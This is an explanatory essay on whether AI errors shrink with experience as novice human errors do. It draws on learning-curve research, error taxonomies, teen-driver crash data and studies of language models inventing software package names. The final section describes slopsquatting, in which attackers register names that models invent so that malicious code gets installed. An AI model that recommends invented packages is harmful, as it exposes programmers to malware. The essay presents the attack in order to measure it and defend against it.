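# Whether AI errors shrink with experience the way novice human errors do

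## What experience means for a person and for an AI system

A new clerk who books an invoice to the wrong account will usually do better the next day if a supervisor points out the mistake. An AI model's weights, the numbers inside it that training sets, normally stay the same while people use it. A model with fixed weights and no memory starts each day exactly as it started the day before, however often a supervisor has corrected it.

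The usual way to describe the clerk's progress is a learning curve, which shows how the rate of error (or the time a task takes) changes with experience. For people new to a job, the curve mostly falls. Employers want to know whether an AI system's curve falls too, since a system that makes too many mistakes in its first month might still be worth having if most of them are gone by the sixth. The answer depends on what counts as experience, and for an AI system at least four things do.

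### Why the weights stay fixed

Transformer's early 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn* describes a model as a large network of connections, each with a weight that governs how strongly one unit influences another. Training adjusts the weights until the network responds usefully. The developer then freezes them and releases the model. Telling the model that an answer was excellent or terrible does not change its weights. A chatbot that seems to remember a customer from last week is retrieving notes from a separate database.

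Developers have reasons to keep a model's weights fixed after release. If every conversation changed the weights, hostile users could quickly teach a model to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably wear away its earlier training. New learning in a neural network tends to overwrite old learning, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist quoted in Transformer, also warned that safety tests done before release may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning afterwards. A fixed model doesn't improve with experience as the clerk does, but its buyer gets the same model that the developer tested.

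### Four routes from experience to fewer errors

Experience can still affect an AI system, in ways that differ in speed and in who does the learning. A model's context is the text available to it while it produces an answer, and an agent is a model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task.

| Route | Who learns | How soon | Horizontal axis of the learning curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training before release | The model | Before the first customer uses it | Training examples or practice attempts |
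| Text in context or memory | The agent: the same model with more notes | Within the session, or by the next job | Turns in a session, or earlier jobs on record |
| Retraining into a new release | The next version, for all its users at once | Usually weeks or months later | Successive releases, or amount of feedback |
| Repairs to the surrounding software | The engineers | When the repair ships | Faults fixed, or software versions |

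Training before release can look a lot like practice. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, give the example of AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind. It began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs, which human mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated a hundred million more, a thousand times as many, by trial and error with a system that checks proofs. Like the clerk, it made attempts, had them checked, and adjusted.

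This works best where a developer can repeat the same task endlessly. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), host Dwarkesh Patel points out that a thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project, but they can't all rehearse the same checkout on Amazon's live site. Winning a court case or building a business is harder still to rehearse, because the outcome may take years and nobody can replay events to see which step mattered. Even a routine task like handling invoices the way one office prefers is hard to rehearse, because the model first encounters that office after training has ended.

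An AI system gains experience fastest from text in its context. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, describes writing an essay with a language model passage by passage. The model's suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad. After Patel rewrote a paragraph and showed it the new version, its suggestions for the next one were good. The improvement was lost when the session ended, so a model can learn quickly within a session and still have to start over in the next.

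Memory is an attempt to carry some experience over from one task to the next. The agent saves notes outside the weights, and the software shows them to the model again in later tasks. These notes can omit important details. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo a hard-won improvement after summarizing a long session, because the summary left out the reason for the improvement. Patel compares the method to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next beginner. The comparison suits skills that are hard to describe, but it is probably too harsh for clerical work, where much of what a newcomer must know can be written down.

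Even good notes help only if the model uses them sensibly. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that early memory features saved irrelevant facts, which models then brought up where they did not belong. Newer models handle their notes better. Learning from notes therefore improves partly through training, which produces models that use them more appropriately.

One obstacle to keeping everything in context instead of using notes is the memory it takes. Patel calculates that the working store of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, grows by 320 kilobytes for each token (a word or piece of a word) it reads in context. Training left the model with only about 0.075 bits of weight per token of training text, since its 70 billion weights of 16 bits each are spread over 15 trillion tokens. Context takes about 35 million times as much storage per token because it preserves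 detail, while the weights compress the training text heavily.

Retraining updates a model's weights with data from its use. Patel's example is Cursor Tab, a model that suggests edits to programmers. It draws on more than 400 million requests a day, but learns only which edits people accepted. As of June 2026, Patel had seen no product that trained different weights for different users, because one user supplies far too little data for present training methods. Engram, a start-up featured in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, is trying to train a single team's knowledge into the weights. For most customers, though, a correction is at best a tiny part of the training data, and the resulting release may not reflect it.

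A new release can also be worse at something the old one did well. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied models that predict when machines at Bosch need maintenance, across 25 product configurations and five years. Older configurations stayed in production as new ones were added, and updating a model on data from a new configuration could make it less accurate on the older ones. Training methods that guard against forgetting lowered cost-related measures by more than 40% relative to the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the new data). These models analyze sensor readings and are very different from chatbots, but the result is a reason not to assume that a retrained model has kept everything it learned earlier.

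The last route does not change the model. Suppose the model sometimes misreads an invoice date as one in the future, and an engineer adds a check that rejects any invoice with a future date. The model will still misread the date, but the check will stop the error before it reaches the accounts. Such repairs can be quick and very effective, but they cover only the faults that somebody has noticed and found a rule for.

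All four routes can operate at once, so a falling error rate is hard to interpret. If complaints about an AI product drop by half between January and June, the agent's notes may have improved, a new release may have arrived in March, or an engineer may have fixed the two worst faults. Only the first explanation gives much reason to expect that more weeks of use alone will reduce complaints further.

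### Errors that come and go, and errors that return

How much experience helps also depends on the kind of error. A random error appears on some attempts at a task and not on others, while a systematic error recurs whenever the same kind of input appears.

Two hypothetical models read the dates on 100 invoices, each with an error rate of 10%. The first has a one-in-ten chance of misreading any invoice on each attempt. The second always reads 90 invoices correctly and always misreads the other ten, because those ten put the day before the month. If each model reads every invoice three times and the majority answer is kept, the first model gets an invoice wrong only when at least two of the three readings fail. If the readings are independent, its error rate falls to 2.8% (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028). The second model's error rate is still 10%.

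Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, recommend asking a model the same question several times in slightly different words and combining the answers. People would not put up with the repetition, but it doesn't tire a model. This method works well for random errors but much less well for systematic ones, unless the rewording happens to avoid whatever triggers the error.

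The second model's errors, however, are generally easier to correct. A single lesson about day-first dates could remove all ten of them if it reaches the notes, the software or the next round of training. No such lesson would fix the first model's errors, because nothing distinguishes the invoices it gets wrong. The danger is that a systematic error can be a blind spot, meaning that its maker does not notice it, and it can then survive any amount of use.

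### Confidence as a warning

A mistake does less damage when it comes with a warning, such as the clerk saying "check this one, I'm not sure". Many AI systems can attach a confidence level to an answer, and that confidence level can be good or bad in two separate ways.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 90 of them are right, it is well calibrated. If only 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

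Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The first reports 70% confidence in every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a supervisor choose which answers to check. The second reports 95% confidence in its 70 right answers and 90% in its 30 wrong ones. It is poorly calibrated, since its confidence averages 93.5% and its accuracy is only 70%, but a supervisor who has learned to recheck everything below 92% will catch every mistake. Discrimination is often more valuable than calibration for dividing work between a person and a machine.

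### The new-employee comparison

In February 2026 OpenAI (2026) introduced Frontier, a platform on which companies build and manage agents, and explained it by comparing it to hiring. Companies onboard people, teach them the institution's knowledge and language, let them learn through experience and give them feedback. "AI coworkers need the same things," OpenAI wrote, and to stay useful over time "they need to learn from experience, just like people do."

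Most of the means OpenAI names belong to the later routes. Agents build memories from past interactions, and managers get tools that show what is working. OpenAI's engineers work with the customer's teams, improve the systems around the model, and tell OpenAI's researchers how the models themselves should change. All of this could plausibly reduce errors, but none of the customer results in the announcement tracks an agent's error rate over time. At one customer, for example, finding the cause of a failed hardware test took about four hours without agents and a few minutes with them.

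Silver and Sutton, known for their work on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), hold a more conditional form of the view. They grant that language models have mostly worked in short episodes, with little or no information carried from one to the next, whereas people carry information across years and correct themselves. They forecast agents that would learn from one long stream of experience, with rewards based on results in the world, such as exam scores or energy use, rather than on a human rater's opinion. Such an agent could adapt through changes to its weights or through information in its context. It could detect failed hardware and work around it, while a fixed system may become less suited to a changing world.

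Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents of this sort. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he objects to the phrase "continual learning" because, he says, all learning is continual. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, Patel summarizes Sutton's position that language models cannot learn on the job and that the field will need a new architecture however much it scales them.

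Some people at the AI labs expected the gap to close sooner. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026, according to Transformer. In late November 2026, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still listed basic learning abilities among the things models lack, and said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, but could not be Patel's video editor. This is one employer's experience, but Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 and has no obvious motive to understate the systems' abilities.

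### Mistakes without a pattern

Schneier and Sanders argue that human errors come at the edges of what a person knows, and that they cluster, so somebody who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong. People also make more errors, they say, when they are tired or distracted. And errors tend to come with signs of ignorance, since a person who is bad at calculus will often say "I don't know" when asked about it. People developed proofreading, double-entry bookkeeping and courts of appeal to deal with mistakes of this sort.

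On their account, language models' errors are spread much more evenly across topics. A model might be as likely to get calculus wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats, and it will sound equally confident whether it is right or wrong. The point about confidence is, in the terms above, a claim of very poor discrimination. Errors that are unpredictable by topic can still be systematic rather than random, if the model gives the cabbage answer every time somebody asks that question.

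When a new clerk gets one tax question wrong, a supervisor knows to check the clerk's other tax answers, and can usually leave the confident answers alone. Neither method works well with an AI system if its errors are scattered across topics and it sounds just as confident when it is wrong. Correcting one mistake would also do little to fix the others if they have nothing in common.

Their essay dates from January 2025, several generations of models ago, and argues from examples without measurements. It also concedes that people answering opinion polls react to small changes of wording, as models do. Models tended to lose facts in the middle of long documents, it adds, but training on more examples of retrieving information from long texts seemed to reduce the problem. That case suggests that some AI errors do shrink with practice.

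The two views can both be true. OpenAI, Silver and Sutton address how often errors happen as experience builds up, while Schneier and Sanders address where errors occur and whether anything signals them. A system's error rate could halve with every release while the remaining errors stayed as scattered, and were stated as confidently, as before. The person checking its work would have fewer mistakes to find, but predicting where they were would be no easier.

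## How human errors fall with practice, and which ones remain

Psychologists have plotted learning curves since the 1890s, but they have mostly timed people rather than counted their mistakes. People can get faster without making fewer mistakes. For example, a clerk may process invoices twice as fast in June as in January and still book just as many of them to the wrong account.

### The power law of practice

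The best-known formula for the curve is the power law of practice:

T = A + B · N^(−α)

Here T is the time a task takes on the Nth attempt. A is the time it would still take after unlimited practice, B is the extra time on the first attempt, and α sets how quickly practice removes that extra time.

Suppose a new clerk needs 10 minutes for the first invoice and could never do one in less than 2, so that A is 2 and B is 8. If α is 0.3, doubling the number of invoices cuts the reducible part by about 19%, because 2^(−0.3) is about 0.81. Ten times as many invoices cut it roughly in half. The clerk takes about 6 minutes over the tenth invoice, 4 over the hundredth and 3 over the thousandth, so the last 900 invoices shorten the task by only about a minute.

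Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, trace how this formula came to be treated as a law. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom took 15 experiments, on tasks ranging from motor skills to problem solving, and averaged the participants in each. A power function fitted all 15 averages better than its main rival, the exponential:

T = A + B · e^(−rN)

Under the exponential, each attempt removes the same proportion of the remaining reducible time. A clerk whose reducible time halves every 10 invoices would reach 6, 4 and 3 minutes after 10, 20 and 30 invoices. Under the power law, the clerk would need 10, 100 and 1,000 invoices to reach the same times.

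In *The Power Law Repealed*, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) fitted a power law and an exponential separately to each person and condition in 17 data sets, and the exponential fit better in most cases. Averaging had helped to produce the power law, because people learn at different speeds. Suppose two clerks each start out taking 8 minutes longer per invoice than they eventually will, and one halves that excess every 10 invoices while the other halves it every 40. Their average excess falls by 33% over the first 10 invoices, but by only 16% between the 80th and the 90th, because the faster learner has almost no excess left by then. The average flattens much as a power law does, although each clerk keeps improving at a constant rate. An error rate that combines quickly fading and slowly fading errors would flatten in the same way.

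Evans and colleagues reanalyzed the same 17 experiments and added one more, using a formula with an extra term for a slow start. This delayed exponential described the data best in a clear majority of the tasks. One task shows how a delay can arise. People check sums such as F + 9 = O, which means counting nine letters on from F. At first they count every time and get only a little faster. Later they remember the answer, and their times drop suddenly. A learner who shows no progress in the first few weeks may therefore still be about to improve.

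All of these formulas describe response times. Whether errors follow the same path depends a good deal on what sort of errors they are.

### Slips and mistakes

In 1983 Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, distinguished three levels of human performance. Skill-based behavior, such as riding a bicycle, runs smoothly without conscious attention. In rule-based behavior, a person recognizes a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, much like following a recipe. In knowledge-based behavior, no rule fits, so the person has to reason from an understanding of how the system works. Training tends to move a task from the knowledge-based level towards the skill-based one. A new clerk has to work out which code an unusual invoice needs, a more experienced one knows the rule for it, and a veteran types the code without thinking.

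People with plenty of practice at the rule-based level can still get stuck when something new happens. Rasmussen quotes operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, who testified to Congress after the accident there. One had read a gauge the way the emergency procedure taught, but the procedure covered only accidents that the designers had anticipated. Another said the operators were still trying to work out which procedure to follow, when nobody had written one for their situation.

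The psychologist James Reason built a classification of errors on these levels. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, separates errors in carrying out a sound plan, called slips and lapses, from errors in the plan itself, called mistakes. A doctor who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams and writes 5 has made a slip. A nurse who forgets a dose and gives it late has had a lapse. A doctor who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease has made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who doesn't know that kidney disease requires any adjustment has made a knowledge-based mistake.

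Experience should do most for knowledge-based mistakes, because it supplies the missing knowledge. The junior doctor needs to learn about kidney patients only once. Experience helps less clearly with rule-based mistakes. An experienced doctor has more good rules to draw on, but can also apply a normally good rule where it doesn't fit, as when a doctor in the middle of a flu epidemic takes a child's meningitis for flu. Other rules are bad, and repeating them makes them more habitual. Reason's example of a bad rule is bending old wires back instead of removing them, a habit acquired by the technician who rewired a signal box shortly before the Clapham rail disaster.

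Slips and lapses partly depend on skill, because people can do a task while thinking about something else only if they can do it without thinking. Reason calls absent-mindedness "the penalty we pay for being skilled". In about 40% of absent-minded slips, a familiar routine replaces the action the person intended. In 1982, for example, a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along their usual single-decker route. The bus hit a low railway bridge and lost its top deck, killing six people.

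Nurses interviewed for *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?* described 16 errors that involved slips or lapses and five that involved mistakes. A nurse with more than five years' experience was busy and gave a patient co-codamol instead of codeine, because the patient had been on co-codamol until a recent change. A newly qualified nurse was unsure how to space "when required" doses over 24 hours, because nobody had explained it properly. The nurses chose which errors to talk about, so the counts don't measure how common each type is on the ward, but the two cases fit what the theory predicts for an experienced nurse and a beginner.

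Skill also affects whether anyone catches the error. *Reducing number entry errors* points out that skilled users pay less attention to outcomes that ought to be routine, so they are more likely to miss a mistyped number. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason's warning that mistakes are much harder to detect than slips and can go unnoticed for long periods, since the person did exactly what they meant to do.

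Knowledge-based mistakes are mostly systematic errors. Slips are closer to random errors, though Reason objects to calling any human error random. Slips are more likely in familiar places, when people are distracted, and when a routine has recently changed, so a supervisor has some idea when to look out for them. This fits Schneier and Sanders's point that human errors cluster.

### Experts and novices in the office

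Prümper, Zapf and colleagues (1992), in *Some surprising differences between novice and expert errors in computerized office work*, looked for this pattern among 174 clerical workers from 12 companies. They observed the workers during their normal work and measured their expertise by asking how long they had worked with computers, how many programs they knew, and how many hours a day they spent at the computer.

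In this study, the experts made fewer errors of knowledge than the novices, meaning errors that come from not knowing something. They made no fewer errors of other kinds, but they spent less time handling the errors they made.

The study is not enough to conclude that practice never makes office workers more accurate. Its three measures of expertise gave different results, and it compared different people instead of following the same ones. If the experts did harder work or more of it, they could have become more accurate with practice and still made as many errors as less experienced workers.

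Handling errors faster is useful even if people make just as many. In *Error handling in office work with computers*, Brodbeck, Zapf and colleagues recorded 1,155 errors among 198 clerical employees in Germany, who spent about 10% of their computer time dealing with errors. That is 48 minutes of an eight-hour day at the computer, so someone who handled errors in half the time would save 24 minutes.

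### New drivers, month by month

The best error curves for beginners probably come from driving, where samples are huge and police keep records. In *Measuring Changes in Teenage Driver Crash Characteristics During the Early Months*, Foss, Martell and colleagues (2011) linked licensing and crash records in North Carolina. They found 256,975 crashes among 629,144 people within three years of their gaining a license to drive unsupervised at 16 or 17.

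In the first month the drivers had 22.79 crashes per 1,000 licensed drivers. By the 36th month the rate was 9.66, a fall of 58%. A power curve with an exponent of −0.273 fits the monthly rates well. On this curve, the crash rate falls by about 17% with each doubling of time since licensing, such as from month 2 to month 4 and again from month 4 to month 8. Injury crashes in the Australian state of Victoria fell by about 19% per doubling.

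This curve is for a whole population, so it has the averaging problem described above and can't show how any one driver improves. The fitted formula also has no floor, so taken literally it implies that crashes would eventually fall towards zero, which nobody expects.

The types of crash are more informative than the total. The categories below overlap because one crash can count as both a left turn and a failure to yield.

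| Type of crash | Month 1, per 1,000 drivers | Month 36, per 1,000 drivers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 22.79 | 9.66 | −58% |
| Driver failed to yield | 4.61 | 0.88 | −81% |
| Driver was turning left | 3.88 | 0.87 | −78% |
| Driver exceeded a safe speed | 2.60 | 0.77 | −70% |
| Rear-end collision | 5.54 | 3.09 | −44% |
| Collision with an animal | 0.14 | 0.40 | Nearly tripled |
| Driver had used alcohol | 0.06 | 0.25 | Quadrupled |

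Crashes fell fastest when they involved a beginner's misjudgment, such as misjudging the gap in oncoming traffic or when to pull out of a driveway. Foss and colleagues attributed these crashes to not knowing better more than to carelessness. They were surprised that crashes involving excessive speed also followed a learning curve. If teenagers sped mainly out of bravado or growing overconfidence, those crashes should not have fallen so quickly.

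Rear-end collisions fell slowly and didn't follow a learning curve. Many are the other driver's fault, such as when someone hits a car waiting at a red light, and the waiting driver can't prevent those through practice. The rise in collisions with animals probably has nothing to do with skill either, since older teenagers seem to drive more when and where deer are about.

All of these drivers had already spent 12 months driving under supervision, yet they still improved quickly once they drove alone. Foss and colleagues were surprised by how much the drivers still had to learn about apparently simple maneuvers. Perhaps the adult in the passenger seat had been making some of the judgments for them.

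The crash rates are per driver, not per mile, and young drivers drive more as they get older. In a national survey that Foss and colleagues cite, 19-year-olds drove 117% more than 16-year-olds. If that held for these drivers, their crashes per mile fell by roughly 80% over the three years, compared with 58% per driver.

Teenagers also grow up during these years, so the fall might be due more to age than to practice. Curry, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2014) separated the two in *Young Driver Crash Rates in New Jersey by Driving Experience*. They followed 410,230 drivers who were first licensed to drive unsupervised between the ages of 17 and 20. The monthly crash rate fell from 229 per 10,000 drivers in the first month to 169 in the sixth, 140 in the twelfth and 98 in the twenty-fourth. Among drivers who had just turned 18, those with a year's experience had 141 crashes per 10,000, compared with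 212 for those in their first month. Early and late starters may differ in other ways, such as family income, but a 33% lower rate at the same age is good evidence that practice itself matters.

Crash rates then jumped when drivers moved to a full license. For at least a year, new drivers in New Jersey hold a restricted license, under which they may not drive late at night or carry more than one passenger (unless a parent is in the car). Drivers who took the full license in month 13 had 158 crashes per 10,000 drivers that month, against 127 for those who stayed on the restricted one. In month 18, the rate was 188 for drivers who switched that month and 104 for those still restricted. The groups had not differed in this way before the switch. Curry and colleagues could not tell whether the fully licensed drivers drove more, drove in harder conditions or took less care. An error rate that has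 fallen for a year under one set of conditions may therefore rise again when the conditions change.

Insurance Journal's *Teen Crash Risk Highest First 3 Months After Getting License* (2018), however, describes a study that recorded 90 Virginia teenagers with cameras and software in their cars. Their combined rate of crashes and near-crashes did not decline over the first year of independent driving. At North Carolina's rate, 90 new drivers would have only about two reported crashes in the first month, so the result must depend heavily on near-crashes and minor bumps. It doesn't overturn the much larger studies, but it leaves open the possibility that new drivers get better at avoiding serious crashes well before they get better at avoiding close calls.

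### Where more experience does not help

Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care*, reviewed 62 evaluations that compared doctors' knowledge or quality of care with their age or years since graduation. Performance got worse with experience on every outcome measured in 32 evaluations and on some outcomes in another 13. Thirteen found no relationship. Two found that performance rose and then declined, and only two found that it improved on some or all outcomes without a later decline.

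Most of these studies compared older and younger doctors at one point in time, and many judged them by how closely they followed current standards, which favors recent graduates. The results therefore don't show that doctors forget how to practice medicine. A doctor could practice exactly as well as 20 years ago and still score lower because medicine has changed. This is drift, a change in the world that makes earlier learning less accurate. Practice doesn't correct for drift unless the doctor learns that the old treatment is no longer the best one, and patients who recover on the old treatment will seem to confirm that it works.

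In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to explain why some professionals can trust their judgment and others can't. Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of judgment, while Klein had studied experienced fire commanders who made good decisions within seconds. They agreed that trustworthy judgment requires an environment regular enough to learn from and long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

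Weather forecasters are the usual example of people who work in good conditions for learning from practice. Weather patterns recur, and a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow finds out the next day whether it rained, and repeats this hundreds of times a year. Somebody who predicts political events a decade ahead has neither advantage. Patterns can be regular even when individual outcomes are uncertain. Poker involves a lot of luck, but the odds are stable and a good player can learn them.

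Feedback can also be prompt but misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor felt each patient's tongue without washing hands in between, and so spread the disease and made the predictions come true. More practice would have made the doctor more confident and killed more patients. Kahneman and Klein concluded that an expert's confidence is not a reliable sign of sound judgment.

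### When errors shrink

The evidence on people suggests six conditions, which apply equally well to a learner that isn't a person.

1. **Similar cases come round again.** A new driver makes left turns every day. The Three Mile Island operators had never met their accident before.
2. **The learner finds out about the error, correctly and soon enough to connect it with its cause.** A clerk who hears in December that "some invoices were wrong in March" has little to go on.
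3. **The error comes from something a lesson can supply.** A missing fact or a bad rule qualifies. A momentary lapse by somebody who already knows what to do usually doesn't, and a checklist or a second pair of eyes will probably do more good than further practice.
4. **The learner treats the error as worth learning from.** According to *Mitigating work conditions that can inhibit learning from errors*, people often ignore routine errors, such as forgetting to attach a document to an email, because they see no gap in their knowledge behind them.
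5. **The lesson is still there when the next case arrives.** People forget, but a clerk normally comes to work on Tuesday with most of what Monday taught. A model with fixed weights does so only if its notes or the surrounding software carry the lesson over.
6. **The conditions stay close to those in which the learning took place.** If the job widens, as it does for a driver with a new full license, or the right answer changes, as it does in medicine, errors can rise again even though the learner has forgotten nothing.

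## Invented package names and other errors that newer models keep

A clerk in their second year builds on the experience of the first, and for most AI products the nearest equivalent is the next release, when the maker swaps in a newer and often larger model. New releases have removed many errors, but some have lasted through several generations. One of the best measured is naming software packages that don't exist, which is easy to count because public registries list the real ones.

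### How a false name becomes a security problem

Programmers rarely write a whole program themselves. They install packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published. Python programmers get most of theirs from a registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from one called npm. A single command downloads a package and can run its code on the programmer's machine. Anyone with an email address can publish a package, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's uploads.

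A language model writes a package name as it writes any other text, by producing likely text. Package names follow loose conventions, so a likely name is not always a real one. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gives an example in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered a question about drawing a diagram of a database by pointing the user to the npm page of a converter called @dbml/sql-to-dbml. That package does not exist, though others with names beginning with @dbml do.

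When a programmer tries to install a package that a model invented, the command normally fails and the programmer loses a minute. But if an attacker has noticed the same invented name and published malicious code under it, the command installs that code. Attackers can find such names cheaply, since Churilov put nearly 200,000 questions to models for about $1,160. The attack is called slopsquatting, a term that dates from April 2025. According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), the term came out of a conversation about registry logs, which show the missing packages that people have tried to install and therefore which false names are most worth registering.

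### The 2024 models

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (*We Have a Package for You!*, 2024) collected 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from 16 models. About half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers took package names from the install commands in the answers. They also asked each model which packages its code needed and which would suit the task, and checked all the names against the package registries' lists.

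The models named 2.23 million packages, and 19.7% of those did not exist. Commercial models, all of them from OpenAI, averaged 5.2%, while open models, whose weights anyone can download, averaged 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

Spracklen and colleagues then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. Invented names are therefore a mix of systematic and random errors. A majority vote over repeated answers would not remove the names that come back every time, which are also the most useful to an attacker.

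### The same questions two years later

In April 2026, Churilov put the same prompts to five newer models, once each, and got 199,840 answers. In November, Churilov checked the package names in the answers against the live registries. A name counted as invented if no such package existed when the model produced it.

| Model or group | Invented names, as a share of all packages named |
|---|---|
| Open models, 2024 average | 21.7% |
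| Commercial models, 2024 average | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the best 2024 model | 3.59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open) | 4.80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% |

The gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least for the one open model in the test. Commercial models have made hardly any progress, since their best rate in 2026 is practically the same as in 2024.

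The comparison is only approximate, despite the decimals. Spracklen and colleagues had asked the models for lists of packages. Churilov did not, and took names from install commands and from the lines of code that load packages. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make their rates look too low.

However, these results do not come from the strongest models at full reasoning effort. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model that ran at its lowest reasoning setting and gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. The two Claude models ran without extended reasoning. A top model with extended reasoning might do better, but Churilov warns that smaller models still in use may be as bad as those of 2024.

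In the 2024 study, the models invented packages more often in JavaScript (21.3%) than in Python (15.8%), but in the 2026 study all five models did worse in Python, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points. A programmer who had learned to distrust JavaScript suggestions would now be giving extra scrutiny to the language with fewer invented packages.

### The same inventions from different companies

Schneier and Sanders argued that AI errors are spread fairly evenly across topics, without the clusters that make human errors predictable. If invented package names were spread that evenly, models from different companies would almost never invent the same one, because there are so many plausible names.

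Churilov found 104 package names that all five models had invented, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These make up less than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names in the study but account for 42% of the times a model used one (2,699 of 6,363).

Just over half of the 104 names are one character away from a real package's name. Churilov suggests that tutorials often call a package by an informal name, and that every company's models were trained on the same tutorials. Models also apply naming conventions too broadly. Ember, a JavaScript framework, has internal modules with names such as @ember/service, which look like separate packages but come only as part of the main package. All five models treated some of these modules as packages to install.

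In the 2024 study, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models. The two results are compatible if most invented names are specific to one model and a small set is common to almost all models.

Tests in other fields show shared errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a second model is a weaker check than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more agreement on wrong answers among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate this agreement because they offer few wrong options, and a mistake in the answer key would count the same correct answer as wrong for every good model. Tests of package names avoid both problems because a model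 can write any name, and that name can be checked against the registry.

Errors in AI-written code cluster in particular places, many of them the same for different models, so the claim that AI errors are scattered is mostly wrong for programming. Schneier and Sanders could still be right that a person would struggle to guess where the errors occur, since a programmer working on a popular topic would see nothing in it to suggest that five models will get the same package name wrong.

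### What a lookup would change

None of the models in Churilov's study could look up package names. A coding agent with access to the registries could check each name before recommending it, which would catch nearly all unregistered names. Developers can add this check to the surrounding software without waiting for a new model.

Showing a model some relevant real packages before it answers is a weaker remedy. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), this cut the rate of invented package names for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%, averaged over the models tested. Spracklen and colleagues got a larger reduction by further training a DeepSeek model on answers that contained only real packages, which lowered its rate from 16.1% to 2.7%. But the share of standard programming problems it solved also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%, so the training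 probably did more harm than good.

Looking up an invented package name won't expose the error if an attacker has already registered the name. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, call this an illusion of verification and point out that attackers can also write convincing documentation for a malicious package. Programmers learn at once that a name was false when the install fails, but they can't conclude from a successful install that the package is safe.

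So far attackers seem to have taken few of these names. Churilov found that someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 within about six months, and at least one of those packages carried malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the others to keep attackers out. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. A list of approved packages would guard against such names better than only checking that a package exists, though somebody would have to keep the list up to date.

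### Requests that nobody could fulfill

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, put the falsehood in the request, whereas the models in the studies above invented the false names themselves. They wrote 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfill and gave them to 17 open models. Some were impossible in theory, such as using a fixed amount of memory to count exactly how many different items appear in a data stream, no matter how many there are. Others asked for something that sounded ordinary but did not exist, such as a package nobody had published.

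A model failed if it wrote the code as though the request made sense, even if it added a warning. Another language model judged the answers and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. Overall, the models failed on 54% of the requests and refused 31%. Most of the other answers were sound but weren't refusals, such as code that quietly corrected a misspelled package name. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 matching requests that were possible, so general caution doesn't explain their refusals.

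| Size of model | Failed on theoretical impossibilities | Failed on plausible but nonexistent things | Failed on nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion weights (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The last column is a subset of the one before it (Rust is another programming language with its own package registry). Larger models did much better on theoretical impossibilities, but only somewhat better on things that could exist but did not.

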